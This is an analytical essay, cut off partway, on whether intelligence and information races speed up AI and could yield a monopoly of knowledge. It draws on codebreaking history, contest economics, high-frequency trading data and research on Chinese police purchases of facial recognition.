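# Competition for Information as a Driver of AI Development, and the Risk of a Monopoly of Knowledge

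## The two claims and the notions behind them

States, intelligence services and companies compete to know more than their rivals, because whoever knows more can bargain, fight or trade on better terms. Artificial intelligence (AI) now plays a large part in that competition by collecting and interpreting information and predicting what people, markets and armies will do next. The first claim is that this competition makes powerful AI arrive sooner. The second is that the competition could end with a single actor who knows nearly everything that matters and uses that knowledge to rule. The claims rest on different evidence, and both use words ("information", "advantage", "race") that need careful definition.

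### A telegram from Tokyo

In November 1921 the leading naval powers met in Washington to limit their fleets. Japan wanted seven tons of capital ships, the largest warships, for every ten that the United States had. On 28 November Tokyo cabled its delegation that, if pressed, it could accept a ratio of 5-5-3 for the United States, Britain and Japan, or six tons for every ten. Herbert Yardley's small secret codebreaking office in New York had decoded and translated the cable by 2 December. *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, a biographical article which warns that the story may be only 80 percent true, says that Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes then had only to keep pressing. Yardley remarked that stud poker was "not a very difficult game after you see your opponent's hole card". The Japanese gave way about a week after the cable was decoded.

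Data, information, knowledge and prediction all appear in this story. The data were the groups of code that passed along the cable. The information was what those groups meant to someone able to read them: Japan would settle for 5-5-3. Knowledge is information that a person has understood and joined to other things they know, so that they can act on it. Hughes could read in the same cable that Tokyo wished above all to avoid a clash with America, which told him why the concession was real. The prediction was that if he held firm, Japan would yield. (Writers draw these lines in different places. The banker Walter Wriston, in *The Twilight of Sovereignty*, also calls knowledge whatever people apply to work in producing wealth.)

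Any of these steps can fail. After Yardley cracked the Japanese diplomatic code in 1919, he had to hire a former missionary to translate the messages because nobody in his office knew Japanese. The *United States Cryptologic History*, an official series, describes two more failures at the conference. British codebreakers could read the main codes of both Japan and the United States, but Tokyo's key instructions ran over cables that Britain could not tap. The Americans could intercept the cables between the British delegation and London, but Yardley's staff could not break the secret British codes. AI mostly helps with the American problem, which was a shortage of means to interpret data, rather than the British shortage of data. In *The Geopolitics of Information*, Rosenbach and Mansted of Harvard's Belfer Center (2019) give an older example of the American problem, the US census of 1880,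 which asked 26 questions and took officials eight years to process. They argue that machine learning is removing that limit.

The telegram may not have been worth much. The *United States Cryptologic History* points out that the 5-5-3 ratio might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded it from strong positions, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's breaking point without codebreaking.

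### Informational advantage and decision advantage

An *informational advantage* is knowing something that matters to a contest sooner, more accurately or more fully than a rival does. Because the advantage is relative, a government can lose it when the other side catches up, even if its own knowledge hasn't changed, and can gain it by keeping its own plans secret. Hughes also did this when he told nobody abroad that he would open the conference by proposing to scrap battleships on a massive scale. The head of the British delegation had to work out his country's policy while waiting to reply.

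Intelligence professionals prefer the term *decision advantage*. In her 2022 book of that name, which Rocky Mountain Navy's *Book Shelf 25-3* (2025) quotes at length, the intelligence scholar Jennifer Sims distinguishes it from mere intelligence advantage, which is superior knowledge for the purposes of competition. Decision advantage means having more options than the opponent and being able to choose among them with more certainty, better timing and greater effect. Sims argues that an intelligence service that seeks to know more must collect better than its rivals, look beyond current threats and policies so that it can find the unexpected, pass what it learns quickly to decision-makers, and keep secrets selectively.

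Her distinction clarifies the Washington case. Hughes plainly had an intelligence advantage over Japan, but if he would have insisted on 5-5-3 even without the telegram, his decision advantage was small, perhaps only greater confidence. Much of the argument about AI and intelligence depends on this difference, since a system may greatly increase what a government knows without adding much to what it can do.

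The US government adopted the term officially. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, made "create decision advantage" the mission in its *Vision 2015* (2008). *Vision 2015* uses the term to mean both improving American decisions and impairing those of adversaries. "Such advantage will not be permanent or absolute," it states, and it describes the gains from intelligence as often incremental and short-lived. Anyone who believes AI could create a lasting monopoly of knowledge has to explain why AI would make those gains last.

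Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, argue that speed alone is not enough, because the situation keeps changing while a command decides, so even a fast decision can rest on an outdated observation. Intelligence agencies also now face competition from private companies. The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* describes dozens of defence technology companies testing AI tools for analysis in current wars, hoping to sell them to governments, while the agencies supply a shrinking share of what decision-makers read.

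### What "perfect information" means

Political writers use "perfect information" loosely to mean knowing more or less everything. In game theory, a game has perfect information if each player, whenever it is their turn, has observed every earlier move, including chance moves such as the deal of a card. Chess has perfect information, but poker does not because the players cannot see one another's cards.

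*Complete* information is a different condition, which requires that the players know the structure of the game, above all one another's payoffs (what each stands to gain or lose from every outcome), and that each knows the others know it. A game can meet one condition without the other. In poker for fixed stakes, everyone knows what a winning hand pays but can't see the other players' cards, so information is complete but imperfect. In a negotiation where offers are made openly but neither side knows the worst deal the other would accept, each side sees every earlier move but lacks complete information.

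Hughes had this last problem before 2 December. He had heard Japan's offers but did not know how Japan valued the outcomes. In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi showed that one can treat ignorance about payoffs as ignorance about a move of chance. In his model, chance first assigns each player a "type" that only that player sees, and then the game begins. Japan's willingness to settle would be part of its type, hidden from Hughes like the hole card in Yardley's poker joke.

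The monopoly claim depends on the notion of *near-perfect information*, which means coverage, accuracy, speed and understanding so high that rivals and subjects can hide almost nothing relevant. Neither condition above describes what people fear when they picture an all-knowing state. A chess player, for example, has perfect information and can still lose, because a player can see every move without understanding the position.

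### The security dilemma and three kinds of race

The *security dilemma* is the usual explanation for why rivals would keep spending on information even if each would be content with safety. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950. A state that arms only to protect itself makes its neighbours less safe. They cannot be sure of its intentions, so they arm as well, and all of them end up spending more without becoming safer, even though none wanted a war.

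Intelligence fits this pattern only in part. Outsiders cannot tell a service that reads foreign cables for reassurance from one that is preparing an attack, so its skill alarms them. But what the service reads may also calm its own government in a way that a battleship cannot. The *United States Cryptologic History* lists, among the uses of diplomatic intelligence, confidence that unknown and unpleasant developments are *not* happening.

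The word "race" covers several different contests:

- An *arms race* is a contest over quantities of weapons. The naval building that brought the delegates to Washington is an example. The head of the Japanese delegation, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, saw that limits could work in Japan's favour, since the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too.
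- A *technology race* is a contest to be first to build something. Jennifer Ewbank, in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, urges the United States to win one. Ewbank, a deputy director of the CIA until early 2024, calls it a national security imperative to reach artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) before China does.
- An *information race* is a contest in which each side invests in collecting and interpreting information because its rivals do. The competition over codes between the world wars comes close.

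That last example also shows that governments can decline to compete, and that a rival's skill puts pressure on a government only once the government notices it. In 1929 the State Department withdrew its money from Yardley's bureau, which closed. As the London naval conference of 1930 approached, the US Navy's own codebreakers warned that Britain probably still had a skilled codebreaking section. They offered the American delegation a safer system for secret cables, but nobody accepted it. The British then seem to have read all the American, French, Italian and Japanese traffic at the conference. American officials took the danger far more seriously only before the next London conference, in 1936, after a British prime minister had told one of their diplomats about it.

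The delegates in Washington could write a number of battleships into a treaty, but no comparable number exists for secrets read. An information race also has no natural end unless one side comes to know nearly everything, whereas a technology race has something like a finishing line, even if the competitors disagree about where it is.

### The claims, premise by premise

The *acceleration claim* says that information races make powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. It needs four premises:

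1. Informational advantage brings states and firms gains large enough that they will spend heavily to get it.
2. Because the advantage is relative, one side's spending gives its rivals a reason to spend more.
3. A substantial part of that spending goes into AI, because AI collects, interprets or predicts better than the alternatives, or more cheaply.
4. The spending advances general AI capability, and other sources of demand would not have paid for the same advances just as soon.

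The fourth premise is the easiest to overlook. Ewbank describes OSIRIS, a CIA platform that uses a large language model to summarise open-source material for officers. This supports the third premise but does not show that the CIA's demand improved language models. Rosenbach and Mansted observe that innovation now comes mostly from the private sector before it finds military or intelligence uses. If so, intelligence agencies may mostly be buying technology that office workers and advertisers have already funded. A race could also direct money to narrow tools, such as face recognition, that do little to improve general capability.

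The *monopoly claim* says that an information race could leave one actor with near-perfect information and the power to rule by it. It also needs four:

1. AI can bring an actor to near-perfect information.
2. One actor can get there well ahead of the rest.
3. That actor can stay ahead, because *diffusion* (the spread of a capability by publication, imitation, purchase or theft) is too slow or too weak to bring rivals level.
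4. Knowledge of this kind gives its holder the power to rule, for instance by exposing resistance before it can organise.

Together, the first three premises imply an *information monopoly*, in which one actor has important knowledge that no rival can obtain or match. The fourth is that this knowledge gives its holder power. The claim ends there, and further argument is needed to show that the holder would use the power for *totalitarian rule*, which seeks to control both private and public life and tolerates no independent centre of power, or that the result would be a *lock-in*, a state of affairs that is extremely hard to reverse.

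The monopoly claim also uses the word "could", which makes it a claim about risk. Evidence that a monopoly is unlikely therefore does not refute it, though it does affect how much anyone should give up to avoid one. The acceleration claim is about the race's actual effect on the timing of AI, so showing that such an effect is possible is not enough to support it.

Either claim could be true without the other. If rivalry over information speeds up AI but every advance leaks to competitors within months, the acceleration claim is true and the monopoly claim is false. Alternatively, consumer demand might entirely set the pace of AI, with intelligence services racing only to apply what the market supplies. That race would not bring powerful AI any closer, but one service might still combine it with data that nobody else has and gain a permanent lead. One can also accept both claims, or reject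 both on the grounds that governments buy mostly narrow tools and keep their secrets badly. The claims are still loosely connected, because if races do speed up AI, a leader may gain more ground before its rivals copy it, which would make a monopoly somewhat more likely. But the same haste might equally produce several leaders at once.

### Where the ideas come from

David Ronfeldt, a researcher at the think tank RAND, called rule by information *cyberocracy*. In the abstract of *Cyberocracy Is Coming* (1992), he warned that optimism about the information revolution should be tempered by an awareness of its dark side. *The Prospects for Cyberocracy (Revisited)* (Ronfeldt and Varda, 2008) reprints most of the essay. Cyberocracy in the narrow sense is a form of organisation that replaces traditional bureaucracy, and in the broad sense a form of government that may redraw the line between state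 and society. Just as aristocracy was rule by the high-born, cyberocracy would be rule by people who know how to find information across institutional boundaries and use it to affect behaviour.

This differs considerably from the monopoly claim. Ronfeldt expected many cyberocracies, some democratic, some totalitarian and some hybrid, and he wrote that the term should *not* mean that intelligence services dominate government. He also thought that information technology tended to erode hierarchies and strengthen networks, which would make a monopoly harder to achieve. He did share one idea with the monopoly claim, that control of information could become a dominant source of power in its own right. Strategists had traditionally treated information instead as a supporting factor behind politics, economics and arms, as Arquilla and Ronfeldt note in *Information, Power, and Grand Strategy*.

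Military thinkers soon took up the theme. In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) predicted that "the side that knows more" would have decisive advantages in future wars, and that neither mass nor mobility would decide them. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff made *information superiority* a foundation of their plan Joint Vision 2010. They meant keeping information flowing without interruption to their own forces while denying the enemy the same, and some officers hoped for near-complete knowledge of the battlefield. Rosenbach and Mansted recall that in the same year Joseph Nye and Admiral William Owens expected better communications to bring more transparency, which would benefit states with benign intentions.

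By 2019 that confidence had faded. Rosenbach and Mansted reported that many states believed they were in a zero-sum race for data, in which one side's gain is another's loss. They cited data-localisation laws in Russia and India, which require companies to store certain data inside the country, and Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Meanwhile, in a separate line of work on AI itself, researchers built formal models of AI races, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked in *Superintelligence* (2014) whether a single project could gain a lead large enough to dominate the world. He meant a lead in AI capability generally, which would bring knowledge of rivals among other advantages.

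Some authors touch on both claims. Rosenbach and Mansted connect the race for data to closer ties between states and their technology industries, and to "information authoritarians" who use machine learning to police their citizens. But they expect democracies to do better in the long run, and they do not foresee one actor with near-perfect information. Ewbank comes closer in a single paragraph, where she urges the United States to reach general AI first, partly because the technology could give the Chinese Communist Party still greater control over society. But she does not mention a monopoly that no rival could match. The full argument, from a race for secrets to a lasting monopoly of knowledge, therefore draws on intelligence studies for what knowing more is worth, economics and game theory for why rivals overspend, and political science and AI governance for what a dominant actor could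 do with its lead.

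## Why rivals overspend on information

Economists traditionally worried that people would spend too little on finding things out, because others can copy a discovery and leave the discoverer with only part of its value. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, described an incentive to spend too much. Whoever learns something before everyone else can profit at their expense, and will pay for that chance even if the knowledge does nothing for society as a whole. Rivals can therefore each spend sensibly from their own point of view, yet together spend more than the information is worth to all of them.

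### Foreknowledge and discovery

*Foreknowledge* means knowing early what everyone will soon learn anyway, such as next year's weather. *Discovery* means finding something that would stay hidden unless somebody looked for it, such as the properties of a material or the millionth digit of pi.

Hirshleifer illustrated the value of foreknowledge with an imaginary economy whose only commodity is corn. Everyone has 100 units now and will have 200 next year if the year is good, or 80 if it is bad. Everyone puts the chance of a good year at 60 percent. Nobody can plant more corn or store any. People can only trade, including promises of next year's corn that pay out only in a good year or only in a bad one. A promise of one unit in a good year sells for 0.3 units of present corn, and a promise of one unit in a bad year sells for 0.5.

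Suppose one man learns that next year will be good. His 80 units of bad-year corn are now worthless, but only he knows it. He sells them for 40 units of present corn, which he trades for 133 more units of good-year corn, so he will eat 333 units next year instead of 200. He can do even better by putting all his wealth into good-year promises and then announcing what he knows. The price of those promises jumps from 0.3 to 0.5, and his wealth rises from 200 to 333.

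The informed man's extra 133 units came entirely from his neighbours. If everybody learns the forecast at once, prices adjust immediately and each person eats the 200 units they would have eaten anyway, so the community as a whole should pay nothing for the forecast.

This changes once people can use a forecast to produce more. Hirshleifer let each person give up one unit of present corn to grow 2.5 extra units next year, but they had to choose in advance whether the extra corn would come in a good year or a bad one. At the old prices, bad-year corn is the better investment. A public forecast of a good year would make everyone switch to good-year corn, and the community would gain corn. But a man who alone has the forecast keeps investing in bad-year corn that he knows will be worthless, because he can still sell it to his neighbours at 0.5. His knowledge improves production only if he publishes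 or sells it.

Inventors can also profit in this way. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to enforce the patent, with little success. Hirshleifer pointed out that Whitney was also the first person able to bet on how the gin would affect the price of cotton and of the land that grew it. The profit from such bets has no fixed relation to the value of the invention, so an inventor's total reward may be too large or too small. Hirshleifer therefore expected overinvestment as a general rule only where people merely trade, and left the question open where they also produce, though people sometimes attribute a broader claim to him.

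Differences of opinion add to the waste. In another of his examples, a horse race costs $100 to run but is worth only $5 to society, for helping breeders identify fast horses. An owner who is sure of his horse expects to win $90 in bets, which is not enough to pay for the race alone. But several owners, each equally sure, will share the cost. Governments that each trust their own analysts more than their rival's could likewise spend more on information than it is worth.

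The older worry that too little information is produced still applies, and Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that AI makes the problem worse. Competition already pushes the price of anything easy to copy towards zero, and AI makes it easier to extract value from whatever is public, so producers who want a return have to rely on secrecy or market power. This is compatible with Hirshleifer's argument, since a society can spend too little on knowledge that everyone may use and too much on knowledge that is profitable only while others lack it.

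### A contest with numbers

The corn example has one informed man and no rivals trying to learn the same thing. Economists use Gordon Tullock's 1980 model to estimate what several rivals would spend. Dickson and colleagues treat it as the first formal analysis of *rent dissipation*, which compares the total cost of competing for a prize with its value.

Suppose *n* rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and each rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival that spends *x*, when everyone together spends *X*, can expect to gain *Vx/X − x*. It does best to increase its spending until one more unit of money brings in just one more unit of expected prize, which happens when *V(X − x)/X²* = 1. If all the rivals are alike, then *X = nx*, and solving gives

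x = V(n − 1)/n² for each rival, and X = V(n − 1)/n in total.

With a prize of 100, the results are as follows:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Average gain for each after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

So ten rivals together spend 90 percent of the prize's value competing for it. The calculation assumes that the prize is fixed and worth the same to everyone, that equal spending has the same effect for each rival, that all of them choose at once, that losers recover nothing, that each cares only about its average result, and that nobody outside the contest gains or loses. If the information were pure foreknowledge, all of that spending would be wasted, since the prize only changes hands.

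If two rivals each spent only 5, both would still have an even chance of winning, and their average net gain would be 45 instead of 25. But a rival that expects the other to spend 5 does best by spending about 17, which raises its own average net gain to about 60 and cuts the other's to about 17. As in the security dilemma, neither can trust the other to hold back, so both end up with an average net gain of 25.

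The model also shows where escalation stops. If the prize is *V* and an opponent spends *y*, a rival's best reply is to spend √(*Vy*) − *y*. With a prize of 100, the best reply rises from 17 to 25 as the opponent's spending rises from 5 to 25, then falls to 16 when the opponent spends 64 and to zero when the opponent spends 100. The acceleration claim assumes that one side's spending gives its rivals a reason to spend more. In this model that is true only up to a point, after which further spending gives them a reason to spend less.

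Inequality has a similar effect. If one of two rivals must pay nine times as much as the other for the same effect, each spends 9 and the total falls from 50 to 18. If a third rival joins two equal ones but must pay at least twice as much as they do, it does best to stay out. However, Cornes and Hartley (2001) show that total spending in large contests approaches the full value of the prize even if the contestants differ, provided that each one's returns diminish as it spends more and even its first unit of spending has only a limited effect.

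Rational rivals will not together spend more than the prize is worth on average, but they can in a particular contest. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* analyses contests in which the highest spender always wins, so each player has to keep its spending unpredictable. With two players, total spending exceeds the prize half the time, and this falls only to 44 percent as the number of players grows without limit. People in laboratory experiments often spend more than the theory predicts. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites several experiments in which they spent more than the prize was worth, and two surveys that discuss why people bid above the equilibrium level. These experiments are weak evidence about how governments behave, because the participants were students playing for small sums.

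### Why some ignorance must remain

Rivals can't keep buying profitable information until nobody has an advantage, at least in a competitive market where information costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz showed why in their 1980 paper, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*.

In their model, traders can hold a safe asset or a risky one. Part of the risky asset's return is predictable, and any trader can learn that part by paying a fixed cost. Those who pay buy when the news is good, which pushes up the price. Those who don't pay can guess at the news from the price, but they can't be certain, because the asset's supply also varies at random and a high price may only reflect low supply. As more traders buy the information, others can infer more of it from the price, so paying gives less of an advantage. The number of informed traders settles where paying and not paying are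 equally attractive.

Without the random variation in supply, the price would reveal everything the informed traders know. Each of them could then stop paying for information and do just as well by watching the price. But if all of them stopped, the price would reveal nothing, and any one trader could profit by paying again, so there would be no stable outcome. Traders can therefore profit from buying information only if prices leave some of it unrevealed. Grossman and Stiglitz called this "an equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", and they expressly left open whether more informative prices would be good for society.

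In this model, prices become more informative as information gets cheaper, and below a certain cost every trader buys the information. Nobody then has an edge, and trading stops. AI tools can therefore weaken the motive to race if they make information cheap for all sides, but they strengthen it if only one side has them.

When traders act on private information, they move the market price, which reveals some of what they know. Intelligence services don't reveal their knowledge this way, so they can keep an advantage for longer. But a government can still reveal what it knows by acting on it. If its negotiators always seem to know how far the other side will go, the other side will eventually suspect that its codes have been broken and change them. To protect a source, a government may have to leave some intelligence unused, and it then gets no return on what it spent to collect it.

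### A race measured in microseconds

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is an information race that researchers have measured directly. Much of the competition is over *latency arbitrage*, which means profiting by reacting first to public news. For example, when the price of American share-index futures jumps in Chicago, traders elsewhere still have offers standing at outdated prices. The fastest firms trade at those prices before the slower traders can cancel their offers. The fastest firms' advantage is almost pure foreknowledge, because the slower traders would have corrected their prices a moment later anyway.

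Ordinary market records show only the winners, because a failed attempt to trade doesn't change the list of standing orders. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses data that also show the losers. The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, used its legal powers to request all the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange. The data cover the 350 largest British companies over 43 trading days between August and October 2015, and contain about 2.2 billion messages, including the replies that told traders they were too late.

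To count as a race, a burst of messages had to meet four conditions. At least two participants had to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one had to try to trade against a standing offer, while the others tried to do the same or to cancel their own. At least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have reacted to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the researchers capped it at 500. They counted two trading desks of the same firm as separate participants, which may have slightly inflated the number of races.

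They found about 537 races a day in the average share among the hundred largest companies, or roughly one a minute. The first winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in such a share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet races accounted for about 22 percent of the trading volume in the hundred companies. Six firms had 82 percent of the wins and also most of the losses. In about 4 percent of races, random delays inside the exchange's computers let a message that arrived second win.

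The average race was worth only about £2, but together the races are worth around £60 million a year in Britain. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the worldwide figure for shares is about $5 billion a year, within a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. This estimate applies London's rates to exchanges that work differently, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It also covers only the prize. Nobody has measured what firms spend on microwave links, undersea cables, specialised hardware and skilled staff to win it. In Tullock's model, six equal rivals would spend five-sixths of the prize, or roughly $4 billion, but the real firms are not equal and the model is very simple.

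Other investors pay for the race, because anyone who posts an offer has to set a price that allows for the risk that a faster trader will exploit it. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce the cost of trading against posted offers by 17 percent. Electronic trading has lowered costs overall, and the waste comes from the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive. If an exchange instead gathered orders over a short interval and processed them together, firms would have no reason to pay for a lead of a few microseconds.

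### From traders to states

A rival's secrets don't fit neatly into Hirshleifer's two categories. Tokyo's private limit in 1921 might never have become public, so reading it was not strictly foreknowledge. But reading it served mainly to move a concession from one side to the other, much as the informed man moved corn. For states, the important distinction is between knowledge that only changes who gets what and knowledge that also spares both sides a loss.

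Knowing their relative strength can spare rivals a large loss by preventing a war. Suppose two states dispute a province worth 100 to each of them, and a war would cost each side 20. If each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects to gain 60 by fighting. No division of the province can give both sides 60, so they fight. If both learn that the odds are even, each expects only 30 from a war, and an equal division is better for both. Avoiding the war saves them 40 between them. Like Hirshleifer's horse race, the war is a costly way to find out who is stronger, and it goes ahead only because both sides expect to win.

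The effect of better intelligence depends on who gets it. If only one side learns that its opponent is weak, it may demand more or discover that a surprise attack would work. The two sides can't simply exchange the facts, because a weak state has a strong incentive to exaggerate its strength and a strong one may want to hide how it would fight. Rivals can therefore gain more in total when both have good intelligence than either would gain from having an advantage.

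Treaty verification is a clearer case of shared benefit. The two rivals in the contest above would each gain 20 if they could hold their spending down to 5, but neither trusts the other to do it. If each could see the other's spending and respond to any increase at once, neither would gain by cheating, and each could spend up to 20 on inspection without being worse off. Even enemy governments have sometimes accepted this logic and agreed to let each other watch. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", chiefly spy satellites.

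Other features of intelligence make the waste worse than in markets. States spend money to hide information as well as to find it, and the two kinds of spending partly cancel out. When one side improves its codes and the other its codebreaking, both may spend more and know only as much as before. Companies also guard their secrets, but states have to defend whole armies and governments against opponents who are willing to steal.

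Secrecy also prevents the publication that limits the damage in Hirshleifer's economy. His speculator wants to publish what he knows as soon as he has placed his bets, and other people can then use it to make better decisions. An intelligence service usually wants to keep what it knows secret, because it may lose its source by publishing. Friendly governments may also both pay to uncover the same secret, as when Britain and the United States each broke Japan's codes before the Washington conference. Allies can reduce this duplication by sharing what they learn, but sharing also makes leaks more likely.

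A state that is far behind may decide not to compete, as the contest model predicts. Slower trading firms in London behaved similarly. The six leading firms tried to cancel their threatened offers in about 35 percent of the relevant cases, and everyone else did so in fewer than 8 percent. The slower firms mostly accepted the losses and charged slightly more for their offers. A small state can't pass on its losses so easily, but it can rely on an ally's intelligence or spend its money on protecting its own secrets.

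### When rivalry becomes a race

Rivals race for information only when the payoff depends on knowing more than someone else. Governments share weather observations because one country's forecast takes nothing away from another's, but they keep their negotiating limits secret because the other side could use them to get a better deal. The larger the share of the gain that comes at a rival's expense, the more each side will spend beyond what the knowledge is worth to the two of them combined.

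The rivals also have to be fairly evenly matched, so that extra spending could change who comes out ahead. One side's growing budget then provokes the other instead of discouraging it. And each must take the other's skill seriously, as the American delegates to the London conference of 1930 did not. (In a contest to build AI, knowing how far a rival has got may also change how many risks each side takes with safety.)

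Rivals overspend on information only if whoever pays for it can use it before others get it for free. Traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model can do this as long as prices stay noisy. If every discovery leaked immediately, rivals would wait and copy. Finally, there must be no one who can remove the reward for getting information first. An exchange can remove it for high-frequency traders by changing how it processes orders. No authority above states could do the same for them, and spying is harder to limit by treaty than battleships are.

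High-frequency trading meets all these conditions under current exchange rules. Intelligence competition between great powers often meets them too, although some of what the services learn benefits their rivals by making war less likely. Where the conditions hold, they explain why rivals spend so much, but not what they buy. An intelligence service can spend the same money on satellites, informers or language models, and only some of those purchases could make AI more capable.

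## Does demand for intelligence make AI more capable?

An intelligence service can advance AI through four channels. It can provide *money* for researchers and machines that nobody else would have paid for. It can give developers *data* they could not have collected themselves. It can influence the *choice of research problems* by deciding which questions to fund or by setting the tests used to measure success. Its secret work can also *spill over* into commercial products when people, methods or machines leave secret programs. The acceleration claim holds only if at least one of these channels advanced AI sooner than ordinary commerce would have.

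### Codebreakers and early computers

In 1943 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England were trying to read German high command messages encrypted with the Lorenz cipher machine. Testing the possible settings by hand took too long. Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, built them Colossus, an electronic machine with more than 1,500 valves (glass tubes that worked as fast switches). It read an intercepted message from paper tape at 5,000 characters a second and counted how often a telltale pattern appeared under each trial setting. An unusually high count suggested that the setting was right. Colossus began work in early 1944, two years before the US Army unveiled ENIAC, which for decades was considered the first large electronic computer.

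The money channel worked very well for Colossus, because the government paid for a machine that no company in 1943 would have funded. But there was hardly any spillover. After the war the British government had its engineers break up most of the machines, Flowers burned his drawings on orders, and the public learned of Colossus only in the 1970s. Some knowledge did spread through people who had worked with the machines. Max Newman, who had run the section that used Colossus, moved to the University of Manchester, where in 1948 a computer first ran a program stored in its own electronic memory. But the engineers who built that computer had learned their trade from radar research rather than from Colossus.

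American codebreakers released more of their work. In 1946 some of the US Navy's wartime codebreaking team founded a company, Engineering Research Associates, which built a computer called Atlas for the Navy's codebreakers and then sold a version of it commercially. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, later paid IBM for a codebreaking machine called Harvest. IBM delivered it in 1962 and never built another. But other customers wanted computers too. The Army paid for ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, and the Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC in 1951. Without the codebreakers, electronic computers would probably have arrived only a little later.

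Codebreaking may have done more for AI through mathematics. In the 1960s, Leonard Baum and his colleagues studied *hidden Markov models* at the Institute for Defense Analyses in Princeton, which did research for the NSA. These models assume that an observed sequence, such as a recorded waveform, is produced by a hidden one, such as the sounds a speaker intends. Baum's method for fitting a model starts with a rough guess, works out how probable each hidden sequence is, adjusts the model to fit, and repeats until the model stops improving. The institute let him publish it. James Baker, who had come across hidden Markov models in a summer job there, applied them to speech in the 1970s, as did a group at IBM. The models dominated speech recognition from the 1980s until about 2010.

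### Speech and translation

During the Cold War, American agencies had far more Russian text than their linguists could read. In January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated about sixty Russian sentences using a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. The CIA and the armed forces, among others, then paid for more research. In 1966 a government advisory committee reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much, and most of the funding stopped. Strong demand for translation had sustained a decade of research, but researchers did not yet have the computers or the data to meet it.

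DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a similar experience with speech. From 1971 it paid for five years of work on systems meant to follow connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. One system, Harpy, managed this, but DARPA then cut the funding because the results were still far from practical. When it returned to speech in the 1980s, this time it gave all its contractors the same recordings to train their systems on. A government standards laboratory then scored the systems on recordings they had not been trained on, so everyone could see which methods worked. DARPA also paid for Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations recorded around 1990. Microsoft was still using it in 2016 to argue that its software transcribed speech as well as professionals did.

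Tests like these also shaped machine translation. In 2002 IBM researchers, partly funded by DARPA, proposed BLEU, a score that rates a machine's translation by how many short runs of words it shares with human translations. In 2005 Google came first in a government evaluation of translation from Arabic and Chinese, the languages American agencies most wanted translated after the September 11 attacks. Franz Och, who led Google's translation team, had come the year before from a university institute where DARPA funded much of the work. In 2017 other Google researchers used BLEU to show that their new neural network design, the *transformer*, translated better than earlier systems. Nearly all large language models now use this design.

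The agencies therefore helped keep translation research going and paid for the tests used to measure results, while Google, which made its money from advertising, paid for the breakthrough. Without the agencies' tests, researchers would have found it harder to tell good ideas from bad ones. But Google needed to translate web pages in any case, and it would surely have found some way to measure the results.

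IARPA, which the intelligence agencies founded in the 2000s as their own version of DARPA, has concentrated on problems that companies neglect. In its Babel programme, research teams had to build a system that could search recorded speech in a language new to them, with only a few hours of transcribed recordings and a short deadline. Babel also helped pay for Kaldi, free speech-recognition software that many universities and companies adopted. Other government funding has sometimes led more directly to consumer products. Apple's Siri grew out of a DARPA project to build an office assistant, and Google Earth grew out of a mapping company that the CIA's investment fund had invested in.

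### What Chinese police contracts did for their suppliers

These histories show that the channels exist, but not how large the effects were. The best measurements come from facial recognition in China, where the government publishes many of its contracts and companies have to register new software.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied whether police buy AI to control unrest, whether it works, and whether the purchases make the suppliers more innovative. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, which recorded 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those won by 7,837 facial-recognition firms, and counted the software those firms registered. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang province, required a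 system covering at least 30 million people.

When unrest in a prefecture (an area usually centred on a city) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. But a booming city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so the researchers used the weather, which police don't control. A thunderstorm, for instance, may keep people at home on a day when others are protesting elsewhere in China. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted local unrest, then looked only at the unrest that the weather explained. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. This figure depends partly on how the procedure randomly divides the data, and the median estimate from a hundred divisions was 0.24.

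Troubled places buy more facial recognition, so comparing prefectures that have more of it with those that have less would not show whether it reduces unrest. The researchers instead tested whether weather that usually brings people onto the streets had less effect where the police already had a large stock of the technology. A stock one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half, but cameras without facial recognition made no clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect either, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from a general taste for new technology.

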